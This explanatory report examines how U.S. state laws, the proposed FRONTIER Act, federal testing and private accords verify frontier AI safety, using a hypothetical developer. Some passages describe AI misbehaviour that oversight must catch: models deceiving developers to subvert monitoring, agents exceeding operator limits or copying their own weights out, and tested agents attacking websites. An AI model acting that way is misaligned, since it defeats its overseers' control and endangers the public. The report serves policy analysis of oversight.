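# Can federal, state and private AI verification requirements work together?

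## What is AI verification, and what would make overlapping rules coherent?

AI verification means having someone other than the developer check whether a claim about an AI system or its management is true. The claim may be narrow, such as how much computing power was used to train a model, or broad, such as a company's assurance that its model will not help anyone build a weapon. In the United States, verification mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more computing power than a legal threshold, usually 10^26 arithmetic operations. Outsiders can learn some of what matters about such a model by using it, but the rest is in training records, security arrangements and internal decisions, and companies have good reasons to keep much of that confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem and argues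 that publication alone cannot settle whether a company's safety claims are true, and that outsiders are right to be skeptical of a company that checks its own work.

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted no AI safety statute, but several states had passed statutes on AI verification, a federal office had agreements to test models before release, and companies had made their own promises. One developer can therefore face several demands for proof at once, involving different kinds of checking.

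### Four kinds of checking

| Activity | What it establishes | Who usually does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model evaluation | What a particular model can do or tends to do | The developer, a government institute or an outside testing group |
| Compliance audit | Whether the developer did what its own published framework, or a law, says it must do | An outside auditor |
| Adequacy assessment | Whether the safeguards are good enough, even if the developer follows them exactly | An outside assessor with the expertise to judge risk |
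| Incident reporting | That an event of a specified kind has happened | The developer, to a public authority |

Larch, an imaginary developer, has a new model above the threshold. It has published a frontier AI framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks. The framework contains four promises. Before each release, staff will ask the model 500 questions about biology relevant to making weapons. If the model gets more than 60% right, Larch will place a filter in front of it that refuses requests for such information. The filter must stop 95% of a fixed list of test requests, all in English. No more than 40 named employees may have access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy of them could run the model.

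When an outside laboratory runs the 500 questions and finds that the model gets 71% right, it has done a model evaluation. This provides information about the model, but not about the filter or who can copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues credit such tests by British and American government institutes with finding problems that developers then fixed before release. They also hold that evaluations alone cannot support a conclusion about a company, because risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and governance, and because a model can do harm even if the company only uses it internally.

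A compliance auditor then passes Larch after finding that it ran the questions, saw the score exceed 60%, installed the filter, measured it at 97% on the English list and kept the access list to 38 names.

Then a biologist rewrites the test requests in French and breaks some of them into steps that look harmless one by one. The filter stops a third of the requests. An adequacy assessor would fail Larch on that evidence, although Larch has kept every promise in its framework. Larch promised too little, and a compliance audit takes those promises as given. Conversely, if Larch had let three more trusted engineers onto the access list for a week, it would have broken its framework but hardly changed the danger.

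In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) draw the same line between compliance and adequacy. One method they consider for checking compliance is to turn the framework into a list of controls and look for each one, which is roughly what Larch's auditor did. They use "review" for a check against voluntary commitments and "audit" for a check against legal obligations. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, for examining both whether a company's claims are true and how good its practices are. So it is hard to interpret a report that a company passed an audit without knowing which question the auditor was answering.

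The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, makes this distinction. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months would need a compliance audit every year. Only developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need an adequacy assessment. They would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), defined in this bill as a private body with a federal license, to judge whether their safeguards are sufficient for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If Larch had spent $2 billion, it would have to undergo the compliance audit, which it passes, but not the adequacy assessment, which it fails.

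The bill would also have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks. That would narrow the gap if the minimums specified how strong a safeguard must be, as well as requiring that one exist. Still, weighing benefits against catastrophic risk takes far more judgment than checking whether controls are in place. Two competent assessors could disagree about Larch's filter. This may be one reason legislators mandate compliance audits more readily than adequacy assessments.

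Two months after release, one of the 38 employees copies the weights to a private server. Under the FRONTIER Act, the theft of weights is a "critical safety incident", as are loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. Larch would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department once it had reason to believe that the theft had occurred. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. An incident report is the developer's own account, so it becomes verification only when somebody else checks it. But it can reveal the limits of earlier checks, as in this case, where the weights were stolen even though Larch's access list was in order.

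### Three layers of rules, and their legal force

State statutes are the layer with the force of law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead authors, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the closely related state laws that the bill targets. California has also passed a law on standards for IVOs and another creating a registry of AI evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

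The federal layer of AI verification has no statute of its own. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements with several developers for access to their models before release. The administration announced these agreements on May 5, 2026, according to the consultancy EY.

Private commitments and technical standards are the remaining layer. Homewood and colleagues report that the AI companies Anthropic and G42 have committed to commissioning compliance reviews, and that Anthropic is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security.

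What happens to a company that ignores a rule depends on whether the rule is in a statute or only in a bill. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed and a governor or president has normally signed, and courts can impose the penalties it contains. A bill is a proposal and binds nobody. Utah's HB 286, for example, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It never took effect because it died in the state Senate after clearing a House committee without dissent, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

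The FRONTIER Act is not yet law. It was introduced on July 23, 2026, and referred to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It will lapse if it is still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

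An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It can put duties on a private company only as far as the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president that power, and a later president can withdraw it. The order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary federal review of powerful models up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares it with a mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked on the day he took office. Even an order directed against state laws works through federal officials. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), but bringing a challenge does not repeal a law.

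In 2026, the heads of leading AI companies committed in a voluntary accord to evaluations by independent auditors, after AI agents being tested had attacked business and government websites, Jefferson Public Radio reports. No regulator can fine a company merely for abandoning such a commitment, though it may still have some force under other law, for instance if the company has written it into a contract or misled customers about it. A statute can also make a company's own promises binding. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to comply with the frameworks they write, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

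### Four tests of coherence

Calls for "harmonized" AI rules are common, but it is often unclear what would count as success. The following four tests are a provisional way to judge it, and no legislature has adopted them.

1. Joint compliance: a firm can obey all the rules at once.
2. Reuse: evidence that a firm produces for one rule can serve for another.
3. Coverage: no important risk goes unchecked.
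4. Consequence: someone has the duty and the power to act on a failed result.

Rules can differ a good deal and a company can still comply with all of them. If Utah's 15-day deadline and the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline had both become law, Larch could have met both by sending its reports within 72 hours. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gave a harder case at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said some online safety laws require services to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do so. A service might be able to comply by checking a document and deleting it immediately, but only if the law restricts keeping the data rather than collecting it.

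Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to become a common reference point, so that businesses and government agencies need not each investigate a developer themselves. They have mainly buyers of AI in mind. Regulators can share an audit only if they want the same fact about the same system and period, and will accept the same auditor. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct finding may mislead within days or weeks as a system changes, and they want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds. If Larch replaces its filter in April, its March audit is of little use to a regulator in June.

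The French-language hole in Larch's filter is a failure of coverage. If every state required a compliance audit and none required an adequacy assessment, Larch could undergo a dozen audits and still have the hole. Definitions of risk can also leave gaps. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine social harms, such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm, as well as misuse, unintended behavior and information security. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that harmed hundreds of users one at a time would fall outside that definition. The gap in this one bill doesn't establish a gap in the rules as a whole, because another law may well address such harms. People will also disagree about which risks are important enough to cover.

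Homewood and colleagues list possible consequences when a review finds a breach. These range from the company delaying certain actions until it complies in every area to delaying nothing, which is part of the package they call "minimalist". Under that package, Larch could commission a review, fail it and still release its model on schedule. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to the summary from Trahan's office, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The IVO could not stop the model. The Secretary could suspend or restrict it, for 45 days under a provisional order or 90 under a final one, but as the summary describes it, would not be required to.

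The tests for joint compliance and duplicate evidence protect firms from impossible or wasteful demands, but a country with no rules at all would pass both. Coverage and consequence are included to protect everyone else.

### Why uniformity is a different matter

Industry groups mostly ask for one national standard, which would make joint compliance and reuse much easier. Schruers argued at the debate that inconsistent rules fall hardest on small businesses, some of which may withdraw from difficult states. That argument seems stronger for AI law in general than for frontier verification, since any company that the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit would reach has spent at least $1 billion on AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites CCIA's count of 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025, but that count covers AI bills generally.

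Rules can differ and still be compatible, as the two reporting deadlines show. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, proposed at the same debate that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts to ordinary preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Under his proposal, state laws could still differ, and a developer could obey all of them.

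Identical rules would not be enough either. If Congress replaced every state requirement with one annual compliance audit, Larch would pass once instead of several times, but its filter would still have the same hole. If the national rule required only "an audit", two auditors could measure different things, and their results would not be comparable. Although Schruers is interested in a single standard, he told the panel that lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure and against which standards. Brundage and colleagues agree that auditing depends on meaningful standards, and add that companies need strong incentives to meet them.

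## What do state laws require frontier developers to verify?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety statutes that require large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The state attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't. Only Illinois also requires the developer to hire an outside party to check its compliance.

California legislated first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. The law firm Davis Polk says she did so on condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to California's law, and that she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July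 6, 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records bipartisan votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

New York and Illinois took much of the wording of their laws from California's. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms as nearly identical. It reports that OpenAI has endorsed the laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism".

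The comparison below is based on the enacted texts of three state laws. The text of California's SB 53 comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy. The text of the amended New York law comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the text of Illinois's SB 315 comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

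| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Published framework | Large developers only | Large developers only | Large developers only |
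| Report at release | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Outside check | Developer describes its use of third parties | Developer describes its use of third parties | Same description, plus an annual independent compliance audit |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
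| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
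| Federal substitute | For incident reports | For incident reports, with copies to the state | For the whole act, if the federal rule requires equivalent audits |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

### Up to the day of release

Suppose that Larch, the imaginary developer with the leaky biology filter, had revenue of $600 million last year. Its model took more than 10^26 operations to train, including fine-tuning, so Larch is a frontier developer in all three states. Its revenue also makes it a large frontier developer, regardless of how much came from AI.

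With revenue of $400 million, Larch would still have to publish a short report when it released the model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a framework. The main penalty clause in each statute names only large frontier developers, so it is unclear what a state could do to a smaller developer that didn't report an incident.

As a large developer, Larch must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it applies if they are, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. Larch's four promises cover some of this material, and it would have to write the rest. But none of the statutes sets a level that the safeguards must reach, so a promise to stop 80% of the test requests would satisfy them as well as a promise to stop 95%.

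Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks that New York and California mandate identical, though the wording differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. One document will probably satisfy both states, but a New York official would have a slightly better argument against a vague one.

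Larch must also publish a release report before or when it releases the model. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. All three states let a developer put this information in a system card, the technical document that companies often publish alongside a new model. This allows modest reuse, since one document can serve for three statutes and for the company's customers.

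None of the three states requires an official to approve the report or the model. Larch is allowed to publish the report on the day it releases the model, so the state may learn about the risks when the public does.

Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries, which are exempt from public records laws. Companies can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must give the reasons for a redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

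### Describing outside checks, or paying for one

SB 53 deals with outside checking in two places. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards, and the release report must disclose how far outsiders were involved. The framework provision requires only a description, though it may sound like a requirement to have the safeguards' adequacy assessed. The statute sets no minimum number of outside assessments and no qualifications for assessors. On a plain reading, Larch could write that it consults outside laboratories when its managers think it useful, and then report at release that none took part. But if it promised an outside test before every release, it would have to arrange one.

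New York's law has the same two provisions and requires no outside audit. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the original act as requiring annual safety reviews by developers, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Hochul signed the bill, she objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection was to the bill in general, so it doesn't show that she opposed the reviews.

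The amendments replaced the original article with a new one. The only annual check left is the developer's duty to review its own framework, and the maximum penalties are a tenth of what they were. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original would have let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol, whereas a new office in the Department of Financial Services now oversees the law. That office can write rules, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could perhaps demand more information about outside checks, but this power probably does not extend to requiring an audit, because the clause concerns what developers report and publish.

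Illinois requires an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York law, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the audit requirement as part of a shift away from relying on what developers report about themselves.

From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first counts as a large developer if that is later, Larch will have to retain an independent third party every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and Larch can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must show that it is competent, which includes experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Larch chooses the firm, and no official has to approve the choice. (California has separate laws on who may do this kind of work, SB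 813 and AB 1405, but SB 53 does not require anyone to hire them.)

Larch must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can insist that the auditor read the material on its premises, and it can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then writes a report that covers:

- whether Larch has substantially complied, and any material deviations
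- Larch's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larch must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* says that late amendments on auditors' qualifications, the audit's content and the protection of proprietary information answered concerns from Senate Republicans, the AI company Anthropic and the emergency management agency, among others.

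*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. That is true, but it is a compliance audit, the kind that Larch passes. The auditor may recommend improvements, but the statute limits these to how Larch ensures compliance, so an auditor who noticed that the filter fails in French would have no obvious place to report it.

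A second weakness is that the statute lets Larch redact trade secrets and other sensitive passages even when the attorney general requests the report. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials would sometimes obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit. But the statute gives the officials who enforce it no clear right to read the whole report.

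A bad report also has no automatic effect. Larch could face a penalty for skipping the audit or for a breach the audit revealed, but only if the attorney general brought a case. The act does not let the state suspend the model.

### Enforcing a promise that the company wrote

Before SB 53, Larch could have abandoned its framework at little legal risk. The three statutes require a large developer to comply with its own framework and impose a civil penalty if it doesn't. If Larch's framework limits an access list to 40 people and Larch adds three more engineers, it breaks the law, even though Larch set that limit itself.

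The weakness is that Larch chose the limit itself. It could have written 400, or promised to limit access to "appropriate personnel", which it could hardly breach. A precise promise exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one, so the statutes may discourage the precision that would make frameworks useful. Larch can also raise the limit to 60 without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Publication lets customers, journalists and rivals see the change, which may deter companies from weakening some of their commitments.

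This approach is defensible because nobody has agreed on how many people should have access to a model's weights or how many dangerous requests a filter should stop, and a legislature that set either number in 2025 might well have got it wrong. In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little or too inconsistently. The law makes that practice compulsory, which is a more limited aim than making models safe. The legislature also acknowledged that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

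Each statute also bars false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which comes a little closer to covering the French-language hole in Larch's filter. If Larch's staff know about the hole and the company announces that its filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, the attorney general could argue that the statement is materially misleading. Larch would have a defense if it spoke in good faith and its statement was reasonable. That defense is easier to make for a company that never tested its filter in French, so the rule may discourage companies from testing.

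A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. A state could seek several penalties for several violations, but the statutes don't explain how to count violations. If Larch leaves three extra names on the list for a week, that might be one violation, three, or more.

A state also has to find out about a breach. Larch's access list is an internal document that SB 53 doesn't require any outsider to inspect, so the state would most likely learn of a breach from an employee. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, and both require large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's amended act has no such provisions. The best argument for the Illinois audit seems to be that it gives someone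 outside the company a regular reason to check whether the company kept its promise, though it does little to improve the promise itself.

### When an incident has to be reported

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure from California's 15 days. But a report within 72 hours meets every ordinary deadline, and the definition of an incident may matter more than the difference in deadlines.

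The FRONTIER Act would require Larch to report the theft of its weights even if nobody was hurt. All three state laws count theft of weights or loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under their reporting rules, Larch could therefore discover the theft and tell none of the three states until someone was hurt, when a warning may come too late to help.

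A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A state might therefore learn about a deceptive model before it does any damage, but might not learn about a stolen model until someone has been injured.

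### Federal compliance as a substitute

All three statutes contain a deemed-compliance clause, under which meeting a federal requirement counts as meeting a state one. The clauses differ considerably in scope.

California lets developers follow a federal standard in place of its own only for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is aimed at catastrophic risk and whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated standard doesn't have to send the report to California as well. State law still requires the framework and the release report, whatever federal law requires.

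New York's clause is almost the same, but it also requires a developer that uses the federal route to send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to federal authorities. This adds very little work for the developer and keeps the state informed about incidents.

Illinois gives developers broader credit for meeting a federal standard, but on stricter conditions. A developer that meets a designated federal standard complies with the whole act, including the framework and audit duties, to the extent that it meets that standard. To qualify, the federal rule must have equivalent incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways, and require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal law that required only publication and incident reports would not qualify.

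The last condition calls for federal audits of both a developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting. But Illinois's own audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks and release reports, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. A federal audit with the same scope might therefore fail the condition, depending on how strictly the agency read it.

No federal AI safety statute is in force, so a state would have to base any designation on some other federal rule or on guidance. In all three states, a developer that chooses to follow a designated federal standard but fails to meet it violates state law. Nonbinding federal guidance could therefore become enforceable against a developer that chose to rely on it.

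The states offer these clauses and can set their terms, but federal law can preempt state law without their consent. Under its own provisions, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

### Child-safety audits for chatbots

Like the FRONTIER Act, all three statutes fail to cover chatbots that harm people one at a time. California partly closed that gap on September 10, 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119. Lawmakers called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents have sued OpenAI. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version lists the state's Chamber of Commerce among the opponents.

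The law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California, with exceptions for certain educational and workplace products. A companion chatbot is one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). That definition doesn't depend on computing power or revenue, so the law can apply to companies far smaller than Larch.

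An operator that allows children to use its chatbots must assess the risks before it offers a new or substantially modified one, and document measures that reasonably mitigate them. It must also have a protocol for users at risk of suicide or self-harm, and default settings that limit children to two hours a day. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) adds that the operator must undergo an independent compliance audit, and that the audit reports are confidential. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) describes the bill as the first in the country to require independent child-safety audits.

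California's chatbot audit has a firmer standard than the Illinois audit because the auditor can test the product against the statute's two-hour limit, a rule the operator didn't write. But California's chatbot audits stay confidential, while Illinois will let the public read at least a redacted report.

### Enforcement so far, and Utah's next attempt

New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so neither was enforceable as of early December 2026. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, and a published report could take longer because Illinois's law sets no deadline for finishing the first audit.

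California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. The state's attorney general can obtain a penalty only by suing, and a lawsuit would ordinarily be public. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't tell from official files how many have been filed. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

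Utah may become the fourth state with such a law. HB 286, whose 15-day reporting deadline matched California's, is due back in 2027.

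## What do voluntary federal testing and private standards add?

No state frontier law will require an outside check of a developer's safeguards until the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Until then, checking depends largely on agreements, promises and technical standards that a company can decline. Some of these arrangements allow more thorough checks than the state laws do. For example, a federal office can test a model with its safeguards removed, which none of the three state laws provides for.

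### Federal testing by agreement

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Meta is in neither group. In the fall, after President Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

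The May agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026). If CAISI tested Larch's model both with and without its biology filter, it would learn what an ordinary user could get out of the model and what the employee who stole the weights could get, since that employee would have no reason to install the filter.

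A recent chemistry test gives some idea of what CAISI measures. Scale AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI models, developed it with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. These results are useful, but they don't determine how often a model should refuse to answer or whether a company should release it.

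CAISI can't demand a model, delay a release or order a repair. It is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, a November 2026 Associated Press story in La Nación. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

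The same story reports that the center has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on the safety of particular systems had stopped. The tests are much less useful to outsiders if the results aren't published. If CAISI found that Larch's filter fails in French and told only Larch, the company might fix it. But Larch's customers and state regulators wouldn't learn about the failure, and another regulator that wanted to know would have to repeat the test.

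Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. The two accounts aren't evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders can't easily rule that out if the center doesn't publish its findings.

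The center still publishes guidance. On October 16, it issued ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on AI agents that take significant actions without instruction and so breach the limits their operators set. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists recommendations to restrict what agents can access, have independent auditors assess the controls, and report both incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA.

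The federal guidance fills part of a gap in the state laws, which require developers to report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. Under the guidance, a developer would report an agent that copied its own weights to an outside server even if nobody was hurt. The guidance wouldn't cover the theft at Larch, because a person took those weights. It is also voluntary, so a developer would break no rule by ignoring it and not reporting a runaway agent.

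### A classified test for cyber capabilities

The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June 2026 is narrower and more secret than CAISI's work. National security agencies are to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. If a model crosses a classified threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", the organizations that get it early. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after industry pushback, according to PPC Land.

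The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. That would add a second opinion without making the test public.

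Keeping some of this secret makes sense, because a published list of the attacks the government worries about most would help attackers, and a developer could train its model to do well on a published test. The reason for keeping the general rules secret is less clear. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A state that wanted to accept the federal test instead of running its own would have no public document to compare with its law.

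### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the four things that each company promised:

- controls that monitor its models during training and use for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep the models from hacking
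- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the whole arrangement.

Public companies use much the same structure for their financial accounts. This structure gives bad news several ways to reach the top of the company. But none of the four promises includes showing the auditor's findings to the government or the public.

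The auditor checks whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Larch signed the accord, the result of its audit would depend on how the auditor read that phrase. Larch intended its filter to stop 95% of a list of English requests, and it does. Checking only that target would make this a compliance audit. Larch presumably also intended the filter to keep people from building weapons, and a filter that fails in French doesn't do that. Checking the filter against that purpose would be close to an adequacy assessment. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, so six companies could receive clean reports from auditors who had checked different things.

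The signatories are supposed to meet regularly to work out standards, which might solve this problem. But Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination among AI companies to "pace" development.

iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding. The accord isn't legally binding and can't displace a state law by itself. Its text says only that turning its steps into law over time may make sense.

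On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Three other officials lead it with him, including Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The force coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027. But International Business Times UK's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (2026) found its powers unclear the day after the announcement. A month later, the administration still had not explained how it would supervise compliance with the accord, according to Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa*.

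On December 3, members of the force met the signatories, with SpaceX attending for xAI, and the White House announced some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives them as follows:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for its controls, and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

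These dates make it possible to tell whether a company is late, which the accord alone did not. The order is a little odd, since the auditors could arrive a month before the standards they need. The standards are also internal, so each company may write its own. As of early December, none of the deadlines had passed.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some companies have offered to accept more continuous scrutiny than an occasional audit provides. In a September 12, 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same.

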